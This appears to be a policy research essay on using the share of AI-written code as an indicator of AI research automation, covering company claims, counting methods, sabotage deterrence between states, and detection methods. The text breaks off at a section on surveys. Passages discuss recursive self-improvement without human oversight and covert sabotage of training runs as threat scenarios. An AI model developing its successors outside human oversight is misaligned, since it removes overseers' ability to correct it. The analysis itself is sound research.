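# The share of code written by AI as a public indicator of research automation

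## The public claims, and why a government might watch them

Software companies now announce how much of their new code AI systems write. Google gave a figure of more than 25% in October 2024 and 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave more than 90% in November 2026. Such a figure is a *code share*, the percentage of a stated body of code that someone attributes to AI. Companies mostly offer code shares as a sign of productivity, but a government might use them to gauge *AI research automation*, the extent to which AI systems, not people, do the work of developing new AI systems. Google and Anthropic write code partly to build more capable AI, so a rising code share could be a clue that more of this work is automated. Some strategists think states will care enough about such automation to threaten to sabotage one another's laboratories over it.

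Following one change to a program shows what the percentage describes. A programmer drafts the change or gives the job to a *coding agent*, an AI system that takes a written instruction and then edits files and runs programs by itself. The draft goes to colleagues as a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the shared main copy of the code. Automated tests run on it, and usually another engineer reads it, asks for corrections and approves it. It then becomes *merged code*, meaning that it has passed the project's checks and joined the main copy. Much code is never merged, because researchers write scripts for a single experiment and then throw them away. AI now does some of the checking too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude reads proposed changes before they can merge, according to its report *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe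 how much of its own work the company has handed to its models.

### The claims so far

Many of these numbers began as spoken remarks by executives and are loosely worded. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, updated his company's figure on an earnings call in April 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a rough range on stage at a Meta developer conference the same month. Pichai's 75% is better documented because he put it in a company blog post. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* summarised the post at the time, and EconoTimes's *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) dated it to 22 April. Snap's figure and Meta's target are thinly sourced, with one line each in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

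In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. Six months later he told an interviewer that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines that exchange. It estimates that a minority of teams were at 90% and that the average for merged lines across the company was more like 50%.

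In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, announced that AI wrote 100% of his code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he had written no code himself for more than two months. The claim covers only one engineer, but he had given some figures to support it. In a December 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Cherny counted 259 pull requests over thirty days, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed, and credited every line to Claude Code.

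By May 2026, two company-wide figures were circulating for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI. TechSpot reported that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, put it at more than 90%. Favaro and Clark put it at more than 80% in a report that The Next Web covered in early June in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

| Date | Speaker | Code share | What the speaker counted | Where it comes from |
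|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google (Pichai) | more than 25% | new code | The Decoder |
| March 2025 | Anthropic (Amodei) | 90%, as a forecast for about six months later | "code", with no company named | Redwood Research |
| April 2025 | Google (Pichai) | well over 30% | code checked in with the help of AI suggestions that engineers accepted | earnings call |
| April 2025 | Microsoft (Nadella) | 20% to 30% | code in the company's repositories, for some projects | conference remark |
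| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | new code | Semafor |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic (Amodei) | 90% | code "on many teams" | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic (Cherny) | 100% | his own code | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Google (Pichai) | 75% | new code, which AI generates and engineers then approve | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | Snap | 65% | code, with no narrower definition | Semafor |
| Target for mid-2026 | Meta | similar to Google's 75% | code, with no narrower definition | Semafor |
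| May 2026 | Anthropic (Rao) | more than 90% | Anthropic's code | TechSpot |
| May 2026 | Anthropic (Favaro and Clark) | more than 80% | "the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase" | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | more than 90% | Anthropic's code | company figure |

The reported shares are clearly rising. Google's tripled in eighteen months. Anthropic's share of merged code rose faster, from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% fifteen months later. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because the companies count different things, and sometimes people at the same company do too. Rao's 90% and Favaro and Clark's 80% are from the same month. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that leadership's higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while theirs covers only lines merged to production. So the rise from "more than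 80%" in May to "more than 90%" in November may reflect real growth, a wider count, or both.

Google's public figure has not changed since April, and EconoTimes was still citing 75% on 21 October. The newest figure of this general kind covers all of GitHub, which stores much of the world's software. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reported GitHub's finding that coding agents started over 40% of its pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That figure counts proposed changes, many of which nobody will merge, and includes both student projects and commercial software. Still, it suggests that the trend AI companies describe extends beyond them.

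### The steps of AI research

Writing code is one of several steps in developing an AI model. Suppose a team suspects that models would learn mathematics better if the training data came in a different order. The team first has to *choose the question* from hundreds it could pursue. It then *designs an experiment*, deciding which small models to train, for how long, and what difference between them would count as a result. Next it *writes the code* and *runs the training*, which for a large model means keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks. It then *interprets the results*, judging whether a slight improvement is real or due to chance. Finally, it *decides what to scale*, meaning which ideas that worked in small models justify the enormous budget of a full-sized one.

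Favaro and Clark divide the work into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers deciding which experiments to run, what the results mean and what to try next. In their account, by mid-2026 Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that somebody had already specified, but was still well behind them at choosing goals. In one of their examples, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours, when a person would have needed two or three days. This would hardly affect the share of code written by AI, because the useful product was a diagnosis and the fix may have been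 a single line.

*Full automation* is the state in which AI systems develop their successors with no person directing, executing or approving the work. An Anthropic project from April 2026 did not meet this strict definition. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran the tests, shared their findings and tried again, and Anthropic reports that they designed every experiment themselves. But people were still directing the work, because they had chosen the problem and written the rubric for scoring the answers. A laboratory in which AI carried out all six steps would also not meet the definition if a committee of people approved each large training run.

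Full automation is easy to confuse with *recursive self-improvement*, the term Favaro and Clark use for an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor autonomously. Their term describes what a system can do, whereas full automation describes how a laboratory works, so a company might have such a system and still keep people in charge of it. The difference is uncomfortable for an outside government because a company with the capability could quickly change its practice. Anthropic's chief scientist has objected to the practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that, given how uncertain researchers are about alignment, recursive self-improvement without human oversight is something "we must avoid".

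Anthropic's own numbers show how far automation of one step can run ahead of the rest. In September 2026, some months after reporting that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### A threat to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) gives the most developed explanation of why a foreign government would care who chooses the experiments in a Californian laboratory. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

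Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state is close to building such a system, its rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. If the state keeps control of the system, it gains an advantage that no rival could make up, and the rivals' survival then depends on its restraint. If it loses control, everybody is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that stopping the project would be fairly easy, and they describe a ladder of ways to do so. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model disappoints. Then come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, physical strikes on the data centre, and finally wider hostilities. If every state knows that its rivals can do these things, none has much to gain from a dash for dominance. They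 call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

This argument is both a forecast and a recommendation, and the two need different evidence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates it as a forecast, with claims about what great powers will fear and what they will do as a result. Those claims could be false even if the policy would be a good one. The recommendation is that states should stabilise a standoff they will be in anyway, for example by telling each other in advance how they would respond to particular acts and by siting data centres away from cities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the recommendation by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable one. The open question, it argues, is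 therefore whether the impulse to attack can become a stable deterrent.

Critics doubt that deterrence would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper with some sympathy for deterrence as an alternative to a race, objects that sabotage would probably slow AI progress but not halt it for good. Worse, the paper warns, AI projects might become so well protected against hacking and other quiet sabotage that the threat would rest on missiles alone. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

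Whoever is right about that, a threat of this sort needs a trigger. The stage just before superintelligence is a better candidate than superintelligence itself, because by then it may be too late to act. Hendrycks and colleagues identify that earlier stage as fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish from research in which AI only assists. They imagine ten thousand copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if all those copies made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival that noticed three months late would have missed what used to be two and a half years of progress.

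Automated research has two advantages as a *threshold*, a level at which states have said, or might agree, that they will respond. It comes before the outcome they fear, and waiting becomes dangerous once it is reached. Its disadvantage is that nobody can see it, since a data centre draws much the same power whether a person or a model picked the next experiment. Favaro and Clark, writing about a negotiated pause and not about sabotage, remark that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that any credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Hendrycks and colleagues list the definition of escalation thresholds among the problems still to solve. If a state decided too early that the threshold had been crossed, it might attack a laboratory that people still ran, and if it decided too late, it would have deterred nobody.

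### A number that anyone can collect

Code share might fill that gap. One alternative is to study a company from the inside, but a foreign ministry could not expect to be invited to do so. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), this took an invitation from the company, internal data supplied over about eleven weeks, and interviews with staff. The public still got only part of the result, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it did this because the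 material could help other AI developers go faster.

Companies have tended to keep other technical measures private as well. Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

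A government can track the share of code written by AI without an invitation or an agreement. Executives volunteer the figure to investors and customers, partly because several of their companies sell coding tools. Because it is a percentage, an analyst can plot it, compare it with last year's and write it into a draft agreement. Companies release new figures fairly often, though on their own schedule. Google gave four in the eighteen months to April 2026. Collecting the figures costs a government very little, and companies would probably keep releasing them even if relations broke down and inspections ended.

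The indicator would not serve every government equally. All the companies in the table are American, so an official in Beijing can follow the American numbers from quarter to quarter, but an official in Washington would need another source for the same numbers on Chinese laboratories.

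## What a code-share figure counts

Every percentage in the table of claims is a fraction. Somebody counted the code that AI wrote, divided it by a larger quantity of code and published the result, usually without saying what either quantity was. Goldman (2025), in *The new CEO flex*, asked Google, Microsoft and Salesforce how they had calculated the percentages their chief executives were quoting, and spokespeople for all three declined to give any details. Two companies could therefore work in exactly the same way, report honestly and still publish very different numbers. Six questions account for most of the possible difference:

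1. **Unit.** Did the company count characters, lines or whole changes?
2. **Stage.** Did it count code that AI suggested, that an engineer accepted, that somebody committed (saved to the project's history), that merged, or that was still in use some time later?
3. **Body of code.** Did it count only production software, meaning the code that runs products and shared systems, or also one-off scripts and experiments?
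4. **Machine-generated files.** Did it include files that ordinary software tools produce automatically?
5. **Attribution.** How did it record whether a line came from AI or from a person?
6. **Written or assisted.** Did AI have to write the code, or was it enough that AI helped?

### From suggestion to surviving code

The choice of unit can change a figure greatly. Characters are the finest unit, and Google has used them. Lines are more common, although one line may hold a single bracket and the next a long formula. In its dashboards for business customers, Anthropic counts only "effective lines", which have more than three characters and contain more than brackets or trivial punctuation. The same dashboards show a share of pull requests, and a whole pull request counts toward AI's share if it contains a single line from Claude Code. Suppose a team merges a hundred pull requests of a hundred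 lines each, and each contains one AI-written line. AI's share is then 100% of the pull requests and 1% of the lines.

The stage at which code is counted matters because much of what AI writes is later discarded. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that the company's engineers accepted 37% of the autocomplete suggestions that stayed on their screens for more than three quarters of a second. Much of the accepted code is also discarded before merging, because an agent may draft a function, scrap it and draft it again. *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a help page from Swarmia, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, warns that an engineer could accept 200 AI-written lines while producing a ten-line pull request. Dividing accepted AI lines by merged lines would in that case give a code share of 2,000%.

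A count of merged lines also treats each rewrite as new code, which raises the share of whichever author rewrites most. In the month that Boris Cherny described, he removed almost as many lines as he added, so the software barely grew. Some of the lines he removed may have been Claude's work from a few weeks before. None of the companies in the table has published the share of code still in use months later, which would be a better guide to how much of the AI's work was worth keeping.

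Code-share figures can also be ambiguous about when the code was written. Most cover new code, but Satya Nadella's April 2025 figure of 20% to 30% was for the code in Microsoft's repositories, which could mean everything stored there, including code from decades before language models existed. AI's share of all that code would rise slowly even if AI wrote every new line, so 20% to 30% would have been astonishing. Nadella probably meant recent code, for which the figure was unremarkable.

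### Scripts and generated files

The body of code counted is probably the most important item on the list for gauging AI research automation. Researchers can safely leave most of their throwaway scripts to AI because nobody will have to maintain them. A count that includes scripts therefore almost always gives a higher share than a count of production code.

I think the wide count is partly inflated, but it also includes relevant work that the narrow count leaves out, such as scripts that run experiments. Those scripts are closer to AI research than the code behind a billing page.

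The main problems with the wide count are practical. Nobody reviews scripts or stores them all in one place, so the total is largely a guess. It is also unclear what to include. Redwood Research asks whether a command that somebody types into a terminal and runs once should count as code. An agent can issue hundreds of these commands in an afternoon, so a company that counted them all would soon report a share close to 100%.

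Machine-generated files cause the opposite problem. When a programmer adds an outside library to a project, a standard tool writes a *lock file*, which lists the exact version of every component the library needs and can run to thousands of lines. Other tools turn a short description of a data format into long files of code. Neither a person nor an AI model wrote these lines. A company's code share is higher if it excludes them from the total than if it includes them, and higher still if it credits them to AI because an agent ran the tool.

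### Who gets the credit

A finished line of code looks the same whoever wrote it, so a company needs some record of where it came from. One method is to log what happens in the editor, noting which characters an engineer typed and which came from an accepted suggestion. Another is to compare the finished code with a record of what the AI produced. Anthropic does this for its customers, and its documentation describes the procedure in detail:

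- When a pull request merges, the software extracts the lines that it added.
- It looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it.
- It strips out differences in spacing, quotation marks and capital letters, then matches the merged lines against what Claude Code wrote in those sessions.
- It gives Claude Code no credit for code that a developer has substantially rewritten, which it defines as a difference of more than 20%.

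Most errors in this procedure lower the AI share. If a change waits a month for review, Claude's work on it falls outside the window. Work that a developer did through Anthropic's programming interface, or through another company's tool, does not count. Anthropic therefore calls the results an underestimate. Some errors could raise the share, since a person may type a short, common line that Claude also wrote in the same file, but these are probably less frequent.

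The cheapest method is to ask people. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, the software company Sonar questioned 1,149 professionals who wrote code or managed developers. They estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. Such estimates rely on fallible memory. The question also covers both a function that AI wrote and a person approved, and a function that a person wrote after asking AI to explain an error message. The second function would add nothing to a count of AI-written lines, but a respondent could reasonably include it in their estimate.

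### One team, six percentages

A hypothetical team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. AI wrote 6,000 of them, people typed 2,000, and ordinary tools generated the other 2,000. 1,500 of the lines that people typed belong to changes in which AI also helped. The team also produces 10,000 lines of scripts that it never merges, and AI wrote 9,800 of those.

| What the team counts | Lines credited to AI | Total lines | Code share |
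|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, when a fifth of the AI lines go unrecorded | 4,800 | 10,000 | 48% |
| Merged lines | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines without generated files | 6,000 | 8,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines without generated files, plus scripts | 15,800 | 18,000 | 88% |
| Merged lines without generated files, with "assisted" lines credited to AI | 7,500 | 8,000 | 94% |
| The same, plus scripts | 17,300 | 18,000 | 96% |

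The team did the same work in every row. If it counted generated files one year and excluded them the next, its published figure would rise from 60% to 75%, an increase of the size that usually makes headlines, even though AI had written no more code.

Only 1,500 lines are assisted, but counting them raises the share from 75% to 94% and cuts the part left to people from a quarter to about a sixteenth. The choices also interact. If the team added its scripts but left the generated files in, it would report 79% instead of 88%.

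Most people probably want to know how much of the code that somebody had to write, and that the company kept, came from AI. The 75% figure measures this. An analyst studying research would also want the 88%, preferably split into 75% of merged code and 98% of scripts, because the separate figures are more informative than any average of them.

### Google's figures

Google once published an exact definition. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that AI-based completion accounted for 50% of code characters, and they gave the formula:

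code share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The formula leaves out pasted text. If an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the AI and pastes 400 from another file, the formula gives 50%, although AI supplied only 30% of the characters. It also counts suggestions when the engineer accepts them, even if the engineer later deletes them. However, the reported 50% covered only autocomplete. Chandra and Tabachnyk gave a separate figure of about 2% for a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings.

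Four months later Sundar Pichai announced that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. Engineers' use of AI had presumably not halved in that time, so he was almost certainly counting something else. He may have included both pasted and generated code, or he may have counted only code that survived until merging, but Google's wording is too vague to tell. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, highlighted his statement that the code was "reviewed and accepted by engineers". From this we know who approved the code, but not whether the 25% is a share of characters, lines or changes.

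Pichai's next version made the unit less clear. In the official transcript, Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalled the earlier number as 25% of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now well over 30%. Code is checked in when it enters the shared codebase, so the stage is clear, but "involves" is much looser than "generated by". If a change counts when it contains just one accepted suggestion, AI could have written far less than 30% of the lines.

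Reporters turned that sentence into several statistics. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) described it as the number of employees who accept AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* reported it both as a share of all code and as nearly one in three code changes. The employee version is wrong. The other two are fair readings of an ambiguous remark, but they would produce different numbers from the same codebase. Analysts should check the transcript when there is one.

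For the later figures of 50% and 75%, Google returned to the stronger wording, in which AI generates the code and engineers approve it. Google does not appear to have said whether either figure uses the 2024 formula, which was designed for an engineer who types and occasionally accepts a suggestion. By April 2026, Semafor reported, Pichai was describing engineers who supervise teams of autonomous agents. An agent writes whole files without anyone accepting them a few characters at a time, so Google must at least have adapted the formula for the 75% figure.

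"Tripled" is too precise a description of the rise from 25% to 75%, because the three or four figures behind it may rest on different counts. AI's part in Google's coding has surely grown a great deal, and a shift to agents would cause such growth. Google may never clarify whether the counts differ. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Pichai now considers the percentage less relevant, and that Google tracks productivity and quality instead.

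### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 is much better documented. It covers only lines merged to production, so the unit, the stage and the body of code are clear. In the footnote defining the count, Anthropic says the figure may be too low because the system that attributes lines to Claude has gaps, and because the unattributed lines include generated code and other material that people did not write by hand.

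People typed some of the remaining lines, which make up less than 20% of the total, but tools generated others, and Claude wrote some that the system missed. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the lines merged to production, and perhaps much less. Suppose the system attributed exactly 80% of merged lines to Claude, and tools generated another 10%. Excluding the tool-generated lines, Claude's share would be 80 out of 90, or 89%. If the system had also missed Claude lines amounting to 5% of the total, Claude's share would be 85 out of 90, or 94%. Anthropic does not give the size of either correction, so these percentages only illustrate how much the footnote could matter.

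The same arithmetic applies to the higher estimate from Anthropic's leaders, who put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included. If the share is exactly 80% for merged code and exactly 90% overall, the company would need as many lines of scripts and experiments as of merged code, even if Claude wrote all of those scripts and experiments. If Claude wrote 98% of them, the company would need 25% more lines of them than of merged code. A company full of researchers could easily produce that much throwaway code. But the leaders were estimating, and they may also have allowed for the gaps in attribution, so the difference between 80% and 90% is not a reliable measure of how much experimental code Anthropic writes.

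Anthropic has published a third figure in its marketing. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the dashboards for customers, put the share at 70–90% of code "written with Claude Code assistance". In January 2026 a spokesperson gave Nolan the same range as the company-wide share of AI-generated code, after Cherny had put that share at "pretty much 100%". The spokesperson's description left out "assistance", but this may make little difference because, according to the announcement, Anthropic counts code as assisted only where it has high confidence that Claude Code was involved. If the company used the kind of line matching it sells, "assisted" lines would be lines that Claude Code more or less wrote.

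The range is harder to interpret. The announcement gives it "across teams", which could mean that the lowest team was at 70% and the highest at 90%, or that Anthropic was unsure of the average. These readings have different implications for the company-wide share, particularly if the teams at the top of the range write most of the code.

The 70–90% also doesn't belong on the same line of a graph as the later 80%. The dashboards exclude lock files, build products and other generated files before calculating anything, whereas the 80% includes generated code in its total. The May figure would have been higher under the dashboards' method. An analyst who saw "70–90%" in January and "more than 80%" in May might conclude that progress had stalled, when the later figure came from a stricter count.

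If Anthropic used the method in the footnote to calculate the November figure of more than 90%, typed lines, generated lines and Claude lines that the method missed together made up less than a tenth of the code it merged, and people had almost stopped typing production code. Unless analysts know which count the company used, they should record the figure as a separate series, not as the next point after 80%.

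### The dispute over Amodei's forecast

The dispute over whether Dario Amodei's forecast came true was largely about these definitions. In Redwood Research's October 2025 analysis, Ryan Greenblatt charitably tested the forecast against Anthropic alone, although Amodei's words could have applied to all professional programming. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, meaning lines added to a codebase that other employees might use or the company might deploy. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code that was useful even once, including single-use scripts.

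Both estimates can describe the same company. Suppose AI wrote half of the merged lines and all of the scripts. The combined share would reach 70%, the midpoint between Greenblatt's two numbers, if Anthropic had two lines of scripts for every three merged lines. To reach 90%, it would need four lines of scripts for every merged line. The first ratio seems ordinary for a research company. The second is possible, but it would mean that merged code was a small part of the code AI wrote at Anthropic.

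Greenblatt also set rules for which code counts, and they are stricter than any the companies have published. He included the kind of work that Anthropic's employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done. He excluded code that models write during training and code better described as training data, because an AI company can produce almost unlimited amounts of both. He probably would not have counted one-off code either. He did count AI-written code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as an extra web page for viewing results, as long as it was the kind of thing people do.

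AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing any human programming. Suppose people on a team type 2,000 lines a month and AI writes another 2,000. If AI's output grows to 18,000 lines while people still type 2,000, AI's share rises from 50% to 90%. A high share is therefore compatible with AI replacing human programming, adding to it, or doing some of both.

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had probably failed in a straightforward sense, and that Amodei should not have called it "absolutely true". The criticism of the wording is convincing, because someone who hears that AI writes 90% of a company's code will think of the software the company keeps, and will not suspect that the figure reaches 90% only if throwaway scripts are counted. Amodei had also been vague about the number. In September 2025 he put it at "70, 80, 90%", a range too wide to confirm a forecast of 90%.

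The 50% estimate is less secure and should be treated as an informed outsider's guess. Greenblatt based it on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, not on a count of lines, and one employee had publicly claimed 90% at a conference. The company later gave a range of 70–90%, but this doesn't clearly refute the estimate, because three months had passed and the company may have counted differently.

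Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true under a reasonable definition between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Anthropic reported its figure of more than 80% in the fourteenth month. Greenblatt's rules cover work that employees might have done themselves, so they would presumably exclude generated files. If such files made up a ninth of the lines merged to production, Claude had written at least 90% of the rest and the forecast had come true, about eight months late. If there were hardly any such files and few gaps in attribution, Anthropic might still have been short of 90%.

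## How to estimate code share from outside a company

An official in Washington who wants to know what share of a Chinese laboratory's code is written by AI has no company figure to start from. Researchers have measured how much AI is used in programming without any company's help by training software to recognise AI-written code, counting the labels that coding agents leave on their work, and surveying programmers. An analyst can use these methods to learn a fair amount about a country's programmers, but very little about its AI laboratories.

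### Classifiers

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) compare six countries using a classifier, a program they trained to distinguish AI-written from human-written functions in the programming language Python. A function is a block of code that does one job.

A classifier learns from examples whose authors are known. For the human examples, the researchers took functions that programmers had put on GitHub in 2018, before capable coding models existed. Programming styles change, so they added solutions from later collections of test problems, for a total of about 4,000. To make AI-written counterparts, they had one language model describe in English what a function did and a second model write a new function from the description alone. The two versions did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style.

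On examples held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.964, which means it would score a random AI-written function higher than a random human-written one about 96% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues then ran it on the work of GitHub users who gave a location in the United States, and on samples of 2,000 programmers each from five other countries.

*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) drew on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* (a summary by the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub) gives 24% for France, 23% for Germany, 20% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The paper's 2025 preprint gave slightly different figures, including 30.1% for the United States and 11.7% for China.

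The researchers also compared each American programmer's output at times of lighter and heavier AI use. They estimated that AI use at late-2024 levels raised commits per quarter by 3.6%, and that only experienced developers gained. Their preprint had put the increase at 2.4%. Commits vary in size, so they are a rough measure of output, and the researchers acknowledge in the preprint that their method is not ideal for separating cause from correlation.

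### How errors shift the estimate

A classifier flags some human-written functions by mistake and misses some AI-written ones. For example, a classifier run on 1,000 functions might flag 90% of the AI-written ones and 8% of the human-written ones.

| True AI share | AI-written functions flagged | Human-written functions flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 76 of 950 | 12.1% |
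| 30% | 270 of 300 | 56 of 700 | 32.6% |
| 90% | 810 of 900 | 8 of 100 | 81.8% |

When AI has written very little, the share flagged is more than double the true share, because there are so many human-written functions to flag by mistake. When AI has written nearly everything, missed detections matter more and the share flagged is too low. Daniotti and colleagues corrected for both errors with a formula:

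estimated share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the middle row, this gives (32.6 − 8) ÷ (90 − 8) = 30%, which is the true share. The classifier can therefore misclassify many functions and still produce an accurate average.

But the formula works only if the error rates from the test hold for the code under study. Suppose newer models write more like people and the classifier now detects only 60% of their functions. If the true share is 90%, it will flag 54.8% of all functions, and an analyst who still assumes a 90% detection rate will report a share of 57%. A change in error rates can also inflate the estimate. If human programmers pick up habits from AI and the false positive rate doubles to 16%, a true share of 30% will come out as 37%.

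The corrected American share was about zero in 2020, as it should have been, and jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gives some reassurance about the 2024 estimate. The comparison between countries is less reliable. All the AI-written training examples came from OpenAI's models, so if programmers in China made more use of Chinese models with a different style, the classifier may have missed more of their AI-written code. Many of them also publish on Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub that the study did not cover.

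### Using a classifier on newer code

These national figures describe 2024 and are too old to use for 2026. They predate both the Chinese DeepSeek model that made headlines in early 2025 and the widespread use of coding agents. Nobody appears to have published a newer series by country.

The closest successor, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests whether detectors can pick out agents' commits when the labels the agents left are hidden. It uses 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects. The best AUC was 0.859. However, agents had labelled only 5.9% of the commits in the test data, and at that share only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged carried an agent's label. The share of flagged commits that were AI-written was probably higher, because some of the unlabelled commits that counted as human must have been AI-written too.

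Most of the clues were in the wordy messages that agents attach to their commits and in the size of the changes. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found much the same for pull requests, where the code itself added almost nothing. These findings suggest that reusing a classifier that looks only at code may not work well, although neither study tested the one that Daniotti and colleagues built.

Detectors also performed poorly on agents that were not in their training data. One had an AUC of 0.524 on Claude Code, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Another's AUC on Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as the format of Copilot's commits changed. Error rates that change this quickly would make the correction formula unreliable, so a new national estimate would need fresh examples from every widely used agent every few months.

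### Labels in public commits

Many agents identify themselves, which makes detection unnecessary. Claude Code by default adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to each commit it makes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) gathered 7.8 million commits with this line from the tool's first thirteen months. Other agents commit from their own accounts or leave instruction files in a project.

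These traces are reliable when present. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 established GitHub projects for them and estimated that between 22% and 29% had used a coding agent by February 2026. The researchers checked about 400 of the flagged commits by hand and found that only 2% had clearly been flagged by mistake. But a trace shows only that an agent took part in a commit, not how much of it the agent wrote.

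The greater problem is missing labels. Autocomplete in an editor leaves no trace, and users can switch off an agent's label, for tidiness or to hide its work. Horikawa and colleagues note that the editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a jump in labelled commits may reflect a new setting.

The choice of projects matters even more. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counted labels in 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. The labelled share of commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. For the first half of 2026, the share was 4.13% in these projects, but the same scan found 1.05% in fifteen large projects that another analyst had chosen. A few owners can also dominate a count. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, the share over the year was 6.84% with Microsoft's own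 projects and 0.88% without them.

The most recent count comes from Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents' public output daily. By 1 December 2026 it had attributed 225.8 million commits and pull requests to agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. The count can't be turned into a share because it has no matching total for all commits and pull requests. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* also warns that some of its large counts can swing by 30 to 40 percent between runs. A sample of the 1,990 newest public pull requests is more useful for estimating a share. Of these, 17.8% carried a sign of an agent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

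By GitHub's count, agents started more than 40% of September's pull requests, or 110 million according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub can presumably see records that outsiders can't. If its count and the count of public labels covered the same pull requests, the labels would identify fewer than half of those that agents started. The two probably don't cover quite the same ones, but the gap suggests how far a count of labels can fall short, so analysts should treat such counts as minimums.

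### Surveys

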